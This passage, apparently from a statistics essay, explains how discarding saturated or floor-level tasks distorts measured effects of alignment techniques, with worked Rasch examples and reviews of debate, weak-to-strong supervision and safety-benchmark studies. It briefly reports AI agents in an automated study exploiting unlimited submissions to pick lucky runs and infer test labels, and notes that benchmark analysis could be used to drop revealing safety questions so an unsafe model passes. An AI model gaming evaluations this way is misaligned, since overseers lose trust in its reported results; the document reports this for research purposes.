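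A team should measure the baseline again after selecting the tasks. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) gives the same advice for studies of people, preferably with measurements from different occasions. In the constructed example, the 92% task would still pass the filter 32% of the time, but its second baseline would average 92%, so the false gain would disappear. Filtering again on the second score would bring the error back.

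The second baseline requires a moderate amount of extra sampling. Screening 100 tasks with 25 samples each takes 2,500 samples. In the mixed example, the team keeps about 61 tasks, so testing the technique on them takes about 1,530 more samples, and a second baseline takes another 1,530. This raises the total by 38%, from about 4,030 to 5,560. A team that tests several techniques on the same tasks needs to run the second baseline only once.

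Another option is to split the existing samples. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies language models by their one-word answers, chose its questions on half of each model's samples and measured their accuracy on the other half. It then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This requires no new samples, but choosing on only half of them makes the choice noisier. Only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same for both halves.

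To measure how much further training alone would reshuffle borderline answers, the team needs a comparison group that doesn't receive the technique. A second run of the same model can't show this. The team could train several copies of the model, choose at random which ones receive the technique, and give the others the same amount of unrelated training. Both groups then attempt the selected tasks again. As McCambridge and colleagues explain for medical trials, random assignment spreads regression to the mean evenly between large enough groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels it.

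Suppose the technique really raises the 92% task to 95%, and the unrelated training has no effect. Compared with the recorded baseline of 85.6%, the technique seems to gain 9.4 points and close 65% of the headroom. Compared with the untreated copies, which score 92% on the rerun, it gains 3 points and closes 38%. The untreated copies must attempt the tasks again, because using the scores from the filtering run as the control group's result would reintroduce the same error.

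## Techniques that work differently on easy and hard tasks

Even with a clean second baseline, a filter can distort the result if the technique works better on some tasks than on others. Two extra terms in the Rasch model can describe this:

log-odds of success = θ − b + T × (δ + ζ)

As before, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. T is 1 when the researchers use the technique and 0 when they don't. δ is the technique's average effect over all the tasks. The *task-specific effect*, ζ (zeta), is how much the technique's effect on one task differs from that average.

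If ζ is correlated with difficulty, leaving out the easiest tasks shifts the average effect in a direction that depends on the sign of the correlation. If the two are unrelated, the average may still change, but only by chance.

In this constructed example, a model with ability 0 attempts five tasks, and the technique adds 1 − 0.2 × b to its log-odds.

| Difficulty | Effect in log-odds | Baseline score | Score with the technique | Gain in points |
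|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 88.1% | 96.8% | 8.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 11.9% | 19.8% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 |

Over all five tasks, the average effect is 1.0 in log-odds and 8.3 percentage points. Dropping the easiest task lowers the log-odds effect to 0.8 but raises the average gain to 10.0 points, so the technique looks weaker in log-odds and stronger in percentage points. Dropping the task didn't bias the log-odds estimate when the effect was uniform, but it does here because the effect varies across tasks.

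The average effect on any set of these tasks is 1 minus 0.2 times their average difficulty. Dropping only the hardest task would raise the average effect to 1.2, and dropping both the hardest and the easiest would leave it at 1.0. If the effect rose with difficulty instead, dropping the easiest task would make the technique look stronger in log-odds too.

Dropping the easiest task hardly changes the conditional estimate, which uses only the prompts that exactly one version of the model passes. With equal numbers of prompts per task, the estimate is 0.91 for all five tasks and 0.90 without the easiest. But neither figure is close to the effect on the easiest task, which is 1.8. Only about 2% of the prompts that the estimate uses come from that task, so it has almost no influence even when the team keeps it.

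A team that plots the effect against difficulty is better off, because the four remaining tasks still lie on the same line. If the line stays straight, the team could work out the effect on the missing task. Extending the line to tasks harder than any in the experiment requires the same assumption.

### Evidence from randomized trials

Education researchers have measured task-specific effects on a large scale. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed 75 datasets from 48 randomized trials in education, economics and health, containing 5.8 million answers to individual questions. They fitted a model like the one above, with a separate treatment effect for each question.

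In some trials, the effect was nearly the same on every question. A program to promote masks in Bangladesh had similar effects on all the COVID-19 symptoms in its survey, which makes sense if masks prevent the infection that causes those symptoms. Effects varied widely in other trials. The effect on one word in an American vocabulary test was more than three standard deviations, possibly because the lessons had taught that word. Effects varied less on standardized tests than on tests researchers wrote for their own studies.

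The correlation between a question's easiness and the size of the effect ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1, but seemed fairly stable for a given program. A school program in Ghana helped most with the easiest questions in mathematics, English and the local language, whereas versions of an American reading program helped more with difficult material. So no general rule predicts which way filtering tasks will shift the average effect, and a team has to measure this for its own technique.

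Variation between questions also makes the average effect less certain. If V is the squared standard error that an analyst would calculate by assuming a uniform effect, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the task-specific effects, and I is the number of questions, then:

standard error of the average effect = √(V + σ²/I)

In the most extreme dataset, this was more than four times the ordinary standard error. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.3 with an ordinary standard error of 0.1, which would stop being statistically significant if σ were above 0.52 on a 20-question test or above 0.37 on a 10-question test. Giving the same test to more people can't reduce the σ²/I term. Likewise, more runs of an alignment experiment on the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks, and discarding saturated tasks leaves fewer of them.

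The same model gives a prediction interval for the effect on an untested question. In data simulated from the results of real antidepressant trials, the average effect was clearly beneficial, but the interval included the possibility that some untested symptoms get worse. An alignment team could calculate such an interval for the tasks it left out, but the formula assumes that those tasks come from the same population as the tested ones. Filtering tasks by baseline score breaks that assumption.

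These estimates depend on the statistical model. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested a related item response model that assumes a constant effect. In simulation, the model recovered the true effect of 2 when it was the same for everyone, but the estimate was substantially biased when the effect varied between people and still averaged 2. So fitting an item response model doesn't guarantee a correct average effect if people, or AI models, respond differently to the treatment.

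Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how an alignment technique's effect varies with task difficulty. Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection method helped on one benchmark and did harm on another, so task-specific effects can be large, but three benchmarks are too few to estimate a correlation with difficulty.

### Mistaking easy tasks for weak models

A technique that works best on easy tasks can look like one that works best for weak models. In another constructed example, a weak model passes 50% of the prompts in an easy task and 5% in a hard one. A strong model passes 95% and 50%. The table shows the average gain over both tasks for three techniques, each of which has the same effect in log-odds on both models.

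| Effect of the technique in log-odds | Weak model's average gain | Strong model's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| +2 on the easy task only | 19.0 points | 2.1 points |
| +2 on the hard task only | 11.5 points | 19.0 points |
| +1 on both tasks | 15.3 points | 13.1 points |

Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the technique in the top row suits weak models and the one below it suits strong models.

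*Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can distinguish the two explanations using answers to individual questions, but not using total scores alone. In the paper's example, a trial of a reading program for second-grade pupils, the program's effect on total scores seemed to depend on how well pupils had read beforehand. The answers to individual questions showed that this pattern arose because the effect was correlated with how easy the questions were.

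### When a change of scale removes the difference

Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of a treatment differs between conditions, such as easy and hard tasks. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978) that some interactions exist only on the scale the researcher used. A test score may rise with ability without being proportional to it, so equal gains in ability can produce unequal gains in score. Any scale that keeps the scores in the same order could then be used instead, and some interactions disappear after such a switch.

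| Scores on task A | Scores on task B | Can a change of scale make the effects equal? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 90% to 96% | Yes, both effects are about 1 in log-odds |
| 50% to 60% | 90% to 85% | No, because one score rises and the other falls |
| 60% to 70% | 60% to 80% | No, because the scores start equal and end unequal |
| 50% to 80% | 60% to 70% | No, because the technique reverses the order of the tasks |

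This objection therefore doesn't apply if the technique helps on one task and does harm on the other, has exactly zero effect on one and a positive effect on the other, or reverses which task has the higher score. It also doesn't apply if both tasks have the same baseline and different final scores.

A change of scale can remove the falling effect in the five-task example, even though the effect is already measured in log-odds. If x is the model's log-odds without the technique, the technique changes it to 1.2x + 1. On the unusual scale ln(x + 5), the effect is ln(1.2x + 6) − ln(x + 5), which equals ln 1.2, or about 0.18, on every task. Dropping the easiest task therefore wouldn't change the average effect on that scale.

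Testing a second model can show whether such a scale really solves the problem. The original model has a baseline of 50% on the task with a difficulty of 0, and the technique raises it to 73%. A second model, with an ability of 1, also has a baseline of 50% on a task with a difficulty of 1, but the technique raises it only to 69%. No scale can make these two effects equal, because the baselines are the same and the results differ. The effect therefore depends on the task and not just on the baseline score.

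Log-odds are especially justified as a scale only if the Rasch model fits the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of their safety benchmarks, and differences in discrimination between tasks can look like task-specific effects of the technique.

Loftus's objection applies to claims about how strongly a technique acts on an underlying ability, but not to a company's count of harmful answers, because ten fewer harmful answers per 1,000 requests is the same reduction whatever the baseline.

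### Debate and the strength of the judge

In *debate*, a method for supervising highly capable AI systems, AI models argue about an answer before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model. Three studies from 2026 found that the results depend on the judge. In the Rasch model, a weaker judge and a harder task lower the baseline in the same way, but the effect of debate may depend on only one of them.

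In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a judge decide whether it was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which only the proposer argues. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

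| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |

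The three large gains were statistically significant, though the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs without a gain, neither condition was met, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough.

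Debate helped both the judge with the highest success rate and the one with the lowest, so the judge's own success rate doesn't explain the pattern. Task difficulty might explain part of it, because debate helped both logic pairs but only one of the three code pairs. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule and that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability.

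They also chose the hardest suitable benchmarks they could find, since most others were saturated or had unreliable labels. This choice probably affected the size of the benefit. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, reducing the share they approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. If the reduction were 8 points on every task, debate would prevent 3.2 wrong approvals per 100 answers where the proposer is wrong 40% of the time, but only 0.16 where the proposer is wrong 2% of the time.

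Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a more cooperative method called *disagreement resolution*. In their version of debate, two expert models had to defend their original answers, while in disagreement resolution the experts looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. Judges chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

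The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which the two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. Picking an expert at random would be right on 50% of these questions, and always siding with the better expert in each pair would be right on 64.6%. Debate did no better than picking at random, and disagreement resolution did slightly worse than siding with the better expert. The filter also enlarges the difference between the methods. If experts disagreed on 30% of all questions and the methods gave equal results on the rest, the 12.9-point advantage would shrink to 3.9 points.

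With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones. Judges had little influence on disagreement resolution. The experts usually reached agreement, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this check, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement resolution probably lost its advantage because stronger judges benefited more from debate.

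Jiang and colleagues left the other pair of experts, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, out of this analysis because the judges paired with them did not vary significantly in ability. That is a sound reason, since finding a trend across judge ability requires judges of different ability. But disagreement resolution won all six comparisons for the excluded pair, by 8.0 to 27.5 points. The finding that it helps mainly weak judges therefore comes from a single pair of experts, and the method's overall advantage was much smaller for that pair.

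In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI judges the same questions, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people took part across five experiments. In the main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but consultancy didn't help them.

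Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers did not give the models a belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

People gained about three times as many percentage points as GPT-5.2, but a change of scale can remove this difference. GPT-5.2 started at 85%, so it could not have gained 16 points. In log-odds, the gains are closer, at 0.66 for people and 0.52 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started almost level and moved in opposite directions. No change of scale can remove that difference, although chance might account for part of it.

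None of the three studies was designed to vary task difficulty while keeping the judge and the debaters the same. The closest evidence is Jiang and colleagues' results on separate datasets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which is especially hard. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts and Gemma-3-4B as judge, disagreement resolution had a 15.9-point advantage on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but a 6.8-point disadvantage on Humanity's Last Exam. With the other experts and GPT-4o-mini as judge, its advantage was 8.0 points on GPQA and 26.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. These results suggest no consistent relationship between the technique's advantage and task difficulty, and the datasets also differ in subject matter.

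### What the remaining tasks measure

Discarding saturated tasks can also change what the average score measures, because those tasks may test something different from the ones that remain. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, includes four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that the leaderboard's 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in three of these datasets. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well enough for an item-level analysis.

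A hundred of the 398 HarmBench prompts in the analysis ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Whether a model recites lyrics depends largely on what it memorized in training, which has little to do with whether it refuses to help build a weapon. If each dataset has equal weight, these prompts make up 6% of the average over all four datasets and 25% of the score on HarmBench alone. A technique that raised the pass rate on copyright prompts by 20 points and changed nothing else would raise the four-dataset average by 1.3 points and the HarmBench score by 5.

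Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single ability could explain the HarmBench results. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and copyright requests predicted held-out answers better than any model with one ability. Even without the copyright prompts, a model with two abilities predicted better than a model with one. They counted an answer as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it full marks, so other scoring rules might give different results.

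Keeping the saturated datasets in the average doesn't fully solve this problem for someone ranking models, because most of the differences between the models' averages still come from HarmBench.

The research institute Ai2 examined a wider set of tests with *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method that uses item response theory to estimate several abilities for each model. Ai2 applied it to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method had no information about what each benchmark was for, but it found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The next table shows the absolute correlation between each ability and the scores on some of the safety benchmarks.

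| Safety benchmark | Correlation with safety | Correlation with general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| ToxiGen | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| WMDP | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| BBQ | 0.06 | 0.85 |

BBQ tests for social bias with questions that also require careful reading, and its scores mostly reflect how well a model reasons. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that lack it, so models that reason better tend to score worse. ToxiGen correlates only weakly with both abilities, but its average score is 92%. Scores that barely differ between models can't correlate strongly with anything, so the weak correlations don't show that ToxiGen measures something other than these abilities.

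Suppose a hypothetical suite contains three jailbreak tests, on which a model already refuses 98% of requests, and BBQ, on which it scores 70%. A training method that improves only the model's reasoning raises its BBQ score by 8 points and leaves its jailbreak scores unchanged. The average gain in "safety" is 2 points over the whole suite, but 8 points without the saturated jailbreak tests.

Removing questions does not always have this effect. Ai2 kept the 10% of questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, while preserving a mix of easy and hard questions. This gave nearly the same picture of the models' abilities. Ai2 warns that someone could use the same information to remove the most revealing safety questions so that an unsafe model would pass. All the models in the analysis date from March 2025 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for newer models.

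In a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used the 134 models with complete scores to examine how the benchmarks relate to each other. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors but less sure about the third.

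HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more harmless ones. The average of all three depends on the balance between these two kinds of test, which a filter can change.

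For example, a model might score 98% on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 70% on OR-Bench-Hard. Suppose a technique makes the model answer more requests of every kind, so its scores fall to 90% on the two refusal tests and rise to 82% on OR-Bench-Hard. The average over the three tests falls by 1.3 points, but a team that had dropped the two saturated tests would report a 12-point gain.

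## Trends across model size when the task set changes

Researchers often test a technique on models of increasing size to judge whether it will keep working as models improve. If a task filter uses each model's own baseline scores, each point on the trend line averages over a different set of tasks. The small models' averages include easy tasks that the large models have saturated, and the large models' averages include hard tasks that the small models could hardly do. The line can then rise or fall even if the technique works equally well on every model.

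In this constructed example, a small, a medium and a large model have abilities of 0, 2 and 4. They attempt three tasks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. The scores follow the Rasch model, and the technique always adds 1 to the log-odds of success.

| Model | Easy task | Middle task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.0% to 73.1% | 11.9% to 26.9% | 1.8% to 4.7% |
| Medium | 88.1% to 95.3% | 50.0% to 73.1% | 11.9% to 26.9% |
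| Large | 98.2% to 99.3% | 88.1% to 95.3% | 50.0% to 73.1% |

The team reports each model's average gain in percentage points. The trend depends on which baseline scores its filter allows.

| Baseline scores kept | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.7 | 15.1 | 10.5 | Decline at the largest size |
| Up to 90% | 13.7 | 15.1 | 15.1 | Plateau |
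| 5% to 90% | 19.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 | Early fall |
| Up to 85% | 13.7 | 19.0 | 23.1 | Steady rise |

With all tasks included, the technique seems to become less effective on the largest model. Dropping results with baselines above 90% removes the large model's smallest gain, 1.1 points on the easy task, and the decline disappears. Dropping those with baselines below 5% as well removes the small model's gain of 2.9 points on the hard task, so the technique now seems to work best on the small model. Lowering the upper cut-off from 90% to 85% has an even larger effect because it also removes two results with baselines of 88.1%, and the technique then appears to become more effective with every increase in model size.

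A team could keep the task mix constant by using only tasks that pass the filter for every model. With limits of 5% and 90%, only the middle task qualifies, and the gains on it are 15.0, 23.1 and 7.2 points. This trend isn't flat either, because the task moves along the S-shaped curve as the models improve, so using the same tasks for every model can still produce a misleading trend.

The average headroom closed over all three tasks rises with model size, from 22% for the small model to 41% and 56% for the larger ones. It also rises under both filters with a 90% cut-off. A team might therefore conclude that the technique weakens with size if it reported points, or that it strengthens if it reported headroom closed, even though the effect in log-odds is 1 throughout.

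Log-odds solve the problem only if the effect is the same on every task. Suppose the technique adds 1.0 on the easy task, 0.6 on the middle one and 0.2 on the hard one, whichever model attempts them. The average over all three tasks is 0.6 for each model. With limits of 5% and 90%, the averages are 0.8 for the small model, 0.6 for the medium one and 0.4 for the large one, because the hard task is dropped for the small model and the easy task for the large one. The team would see the effect decline with model size, although the effect on each task is the same for every model.

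No published alignment study seems to have plotted a trend across model sizes both with and without saturated tasks, so nobody knows how often discarding them has misled researchers.

### Weak supervision from small models to large ones

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained student models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller supervisors. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. They measured PGR, the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student closes. On language tasks, PGR rose with student size, and the median over the 22 datasets was often above 50% for the largest students. On best-move chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, PGR was usually only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

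Some of the contrast between language and chess could come from the PGR scale. Suppose students always cover half the distance in log-odds between their supervisor and their strong ceiling, and larger students have higher ceilings. On an easy task where the supervisor scores 73%, raising the ceiling from 95% to 99% raises PGR from 68% to 84%. On a hard task where the supervisor scores 2%, raising the ceiling from 12% to 50% lowers PGR from 29% to 21%. The scale can't fully explain the chess results, though, because student accuracy on the hard task in this example rises from 5% to 12%, whereas the real students' accuracy flattened and possibly even fell as they got larger.

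Burns and colleagues also found that the value of a technique can depend on model size. Their extra training term for confident predictions, which EleutherAI later tested, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Rescaling the scores can't turn a loss into a gain, so this reversal is better evidence of a real trend than a difference between two positive PGRs. A team that had tried only small students would probably have abandoned the term. EleutherAI's weaker results with open models suggest that the trend may not hold for other model families.

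On chess, training through a chain of supervisors had some success, especially with the largest students. In this method, a small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains the next. It made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modeling.

### From a small student to a production model

Three years later, Anthropic's automated study seemed to show a technique failing at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak supervision, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on this pair, but the method the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

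The method that was transferred to Sonnet 4 was a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It corrects the label on each example by combining an estimate of how likely the supervisor is to be wrong with the student's own preference between the two answers. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process with the trained student's predictions.

The researchers attribute the small gain to the weak signal from the student's own preferences, and suspect that the signal was weak because of how they asked for those preferences. Sonnet 4 had to choose between two answers with a single token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first. If they are right, the method might still work on a large model with a better way of asking.

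They also think that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. Tests on other datasets support this. One method worked on checking mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained predictions were much weaker, although the best method worked on both. Using small models may also have limited the search. Approaches that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the 4-billion-parameter student, but the researchers say they might work on more capable models.

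The PGR on the small models may also be somewhat inflated. The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions, and some used this to pick lucky training runs or to work out the correct labels of uncertain test examples. Part of the apparent drop between the small student and Sonnet 4 could therefore be regression to the mean.

Saturation is a less likely explanation, unless the best possible score was well below 100%. A half-point gain is small in log-odds whether the baseline is 50% (0.02) or 95% (0.11). But people often disagree about which of two chat answers is better, so even a perfect method might agree with the labels only 75% of the time. If Sonnet 4 was already at 74%, half a point would be half of the remaining room for improvement. Measuring a strong ceiling for Sonnet 4 on the same data would show how much room it had.

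The two results differ in method, data, score and how preferences were asked for, as well as in model size. They show that a large PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful gain in production, but we can't tell from them how the effect of weak supervision changes with size. Chen and colleagues kept more of these conditions fixed when they tested other alignment methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

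### How untreated models improve on easy and hard questions

To tell how a technique's effect changes with model size, a team first has to know how the untreated models' scores change with size, which depends on the difficulty of the questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They divided the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty and scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the correct option.

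On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose as models grew. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose steadily. These trends roughly canceled among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its final rise, then climbed sharply. Five other multiple-choice tests showed similar patterns to varying degrees. Wu and Lo argue that this explains some *emergent abilities*, skills that seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

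Dropping the easy questions would make the same models seem to get worse at first as they grew, while dropping the hard ones would make them seem to improve early, get worse and then recover. Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the sharp improvement using only the smaller models. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions and averaged them, which worked better than fitting one S-shaped curve to overall accuracy.

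The sorting probably exaggerates both shapes. Wu and Lo decided which questions were hard from the scores of all the models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The smallest of these models mostly guess, so they do about equally well on every question. The somewhat larger ones will tend to do badly on the "hard" group, because their low scores put questions there. Still larger models weren't used in the sorting, so their scores will tend to move back toward the average.

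But some hard questions do seem to mislead models of a certain size. One asks which way heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option a probability of 18% on average, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without "doesn't". A model has to be able to answer the simpler question before the negation can mislead it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often performance improves predictably. For 46 tasks from an earlier study, they plotted each model's score against its *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth improvement that a simple formula could describe. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes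 that better metrics remove some but not all of this irregularity.

Details of the experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a study whose models were too similar in pretraining loss, but a trend was easier to see in a study with a wider range of models. A filter on baseline scores can also narrow the range of models. In the three-model example, limits of 5% and 90% leave results from only the small and medium models on the easy task, and only the medium and large models on the hard one.

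Model size can affect the kind of errors a model makes as well as the number. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is how much its answers vary around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error.

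One study tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping questions by difficulty as measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed level or fell with size, although that trend was noisy. If researchers dropped the easy questions as models saturated them, they would miss the growing consistency of the errors that remain there, which are the ones that look most like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

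An overall figure hardly reflects the easy questions, even if they stay in the task set. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all questions and divide by the total error, so questions with few errors have little weight. Separating the questions into groups made the opposite trends visible.

The split between bias and variance matters for techniques that combine several answers. When the researchers averaged answers from one model, o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Suppose a technique averages four answers, removing three quarters of the variance. If variance's share of the error on easy questions falls from 60% in a small model to 30% in a large one, the technique removes 45% of the small model's error on those questions and 23% of the large model's. If the share on hard questions rises from 50% to 60%, the technique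 removes 38% of the small model's error and 45% of the large model's. In this example, a team that kept only the hard questions would conclude that averaging becomes more useful as models grow, even though it becomes less useful on the easy questions.

### What a floor rule would have hidden

A rule that drops floor-level tasks removes the early part of a trend. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly such tasks can become informative. It measures capability, not the effect of an alignment technique, but a team testing a technique on agents doing real work would also have to decide whether to keep floor-level tasks. The index's 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as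 the professional's.

In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (about six), and the worst succeeded on 0.8%. Chen and colleagues' filter, which requires a baseline above 5%, would have excluded the whole index for all six agents. Dropping it would have been defensible at the time, since the agents lacked many of the skills the projects required.

This was no longer true thirteen months later. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 41.3%. Two intermediate results come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's July 2026 update.

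| Date of result | Best agent | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | −3.14 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | −1.65 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

With a 5% floor, the record would have started in July 2026 and left out about 35% of the rise in percentage points and about 60% of the rise in log-odds. A forecaster in early 2026 would have had no scores from the index.

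These figures don't isolate the effect of better models. By July, a second agent inspected the agents' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while its competitors had $50. It was tested on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

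A small set of tasks on which success rates are near zero can still give some information about a technique. If a technique had added 1 to Manus's log-odds, its success rate would have risen from 2.5% to 6.5%. With 240 projects in each condition, that increase is about twice the standard error, so the team would have had roughly an even chance of a statistically significant result. The smaller differences between the agents were much less certain, since six successes against two could easily be luck.

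To get more information from the failures, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and say which was closer to acceptable. They converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest agent, was rated 411. By the Elo formula, Manus would win about 64% of comparisons between them, even though both failed on nearly every project.

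Researchers also could not easily have predicted which projects would soon become feasible. According to 新智元, the time a project took people did not predict how hard it was for AI. A filter that relied on AI judges could also have put tasks on the wrong side of a cut-off, because judges that the index's developers had calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score.

### Linking models through shared tasks

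Psychometricians put different tests on one scale by *linking* them through shared questions or shared test takers. Researchers can use the same method to compare models whose task sets were filtered differently, even if some models haven't attempted every task.

Suppose the team in the three-model example knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties. It has only the baseline scores between 5% and 90%, which it converts to log-odds.

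| Model | Easy task | Middle task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | −2 | dropped |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Large | dropped | 2 | 0 |

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. The scale has no natural zero, so the team sets the easy task's difficulty to 0. The small model's log-odds on the easy task are 0, so its ability is 0. Its log-odds on the middle task are −2, so that task's difficulty is 2. The large model's log-odds on the middle task are 2, so its ability must be 4, although it has no score on the easy task. Its result on the hard task gives that task a difficulty of 4.

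If the team does the same for the models with the technique, it finds that each has gained one unit of ability. It can then calculate the gains on the missing tasks, such as the large model's rise from 98.2% to 99.3% on the easy one, and recover the full average gains of 13.7, 15.1 and 10.5 points. This method requires overlap between the tasks that different models attempted. If the small model had attempted only the easy task and the large model only the hard one, and no other model had attempted both, the team could not compare them.

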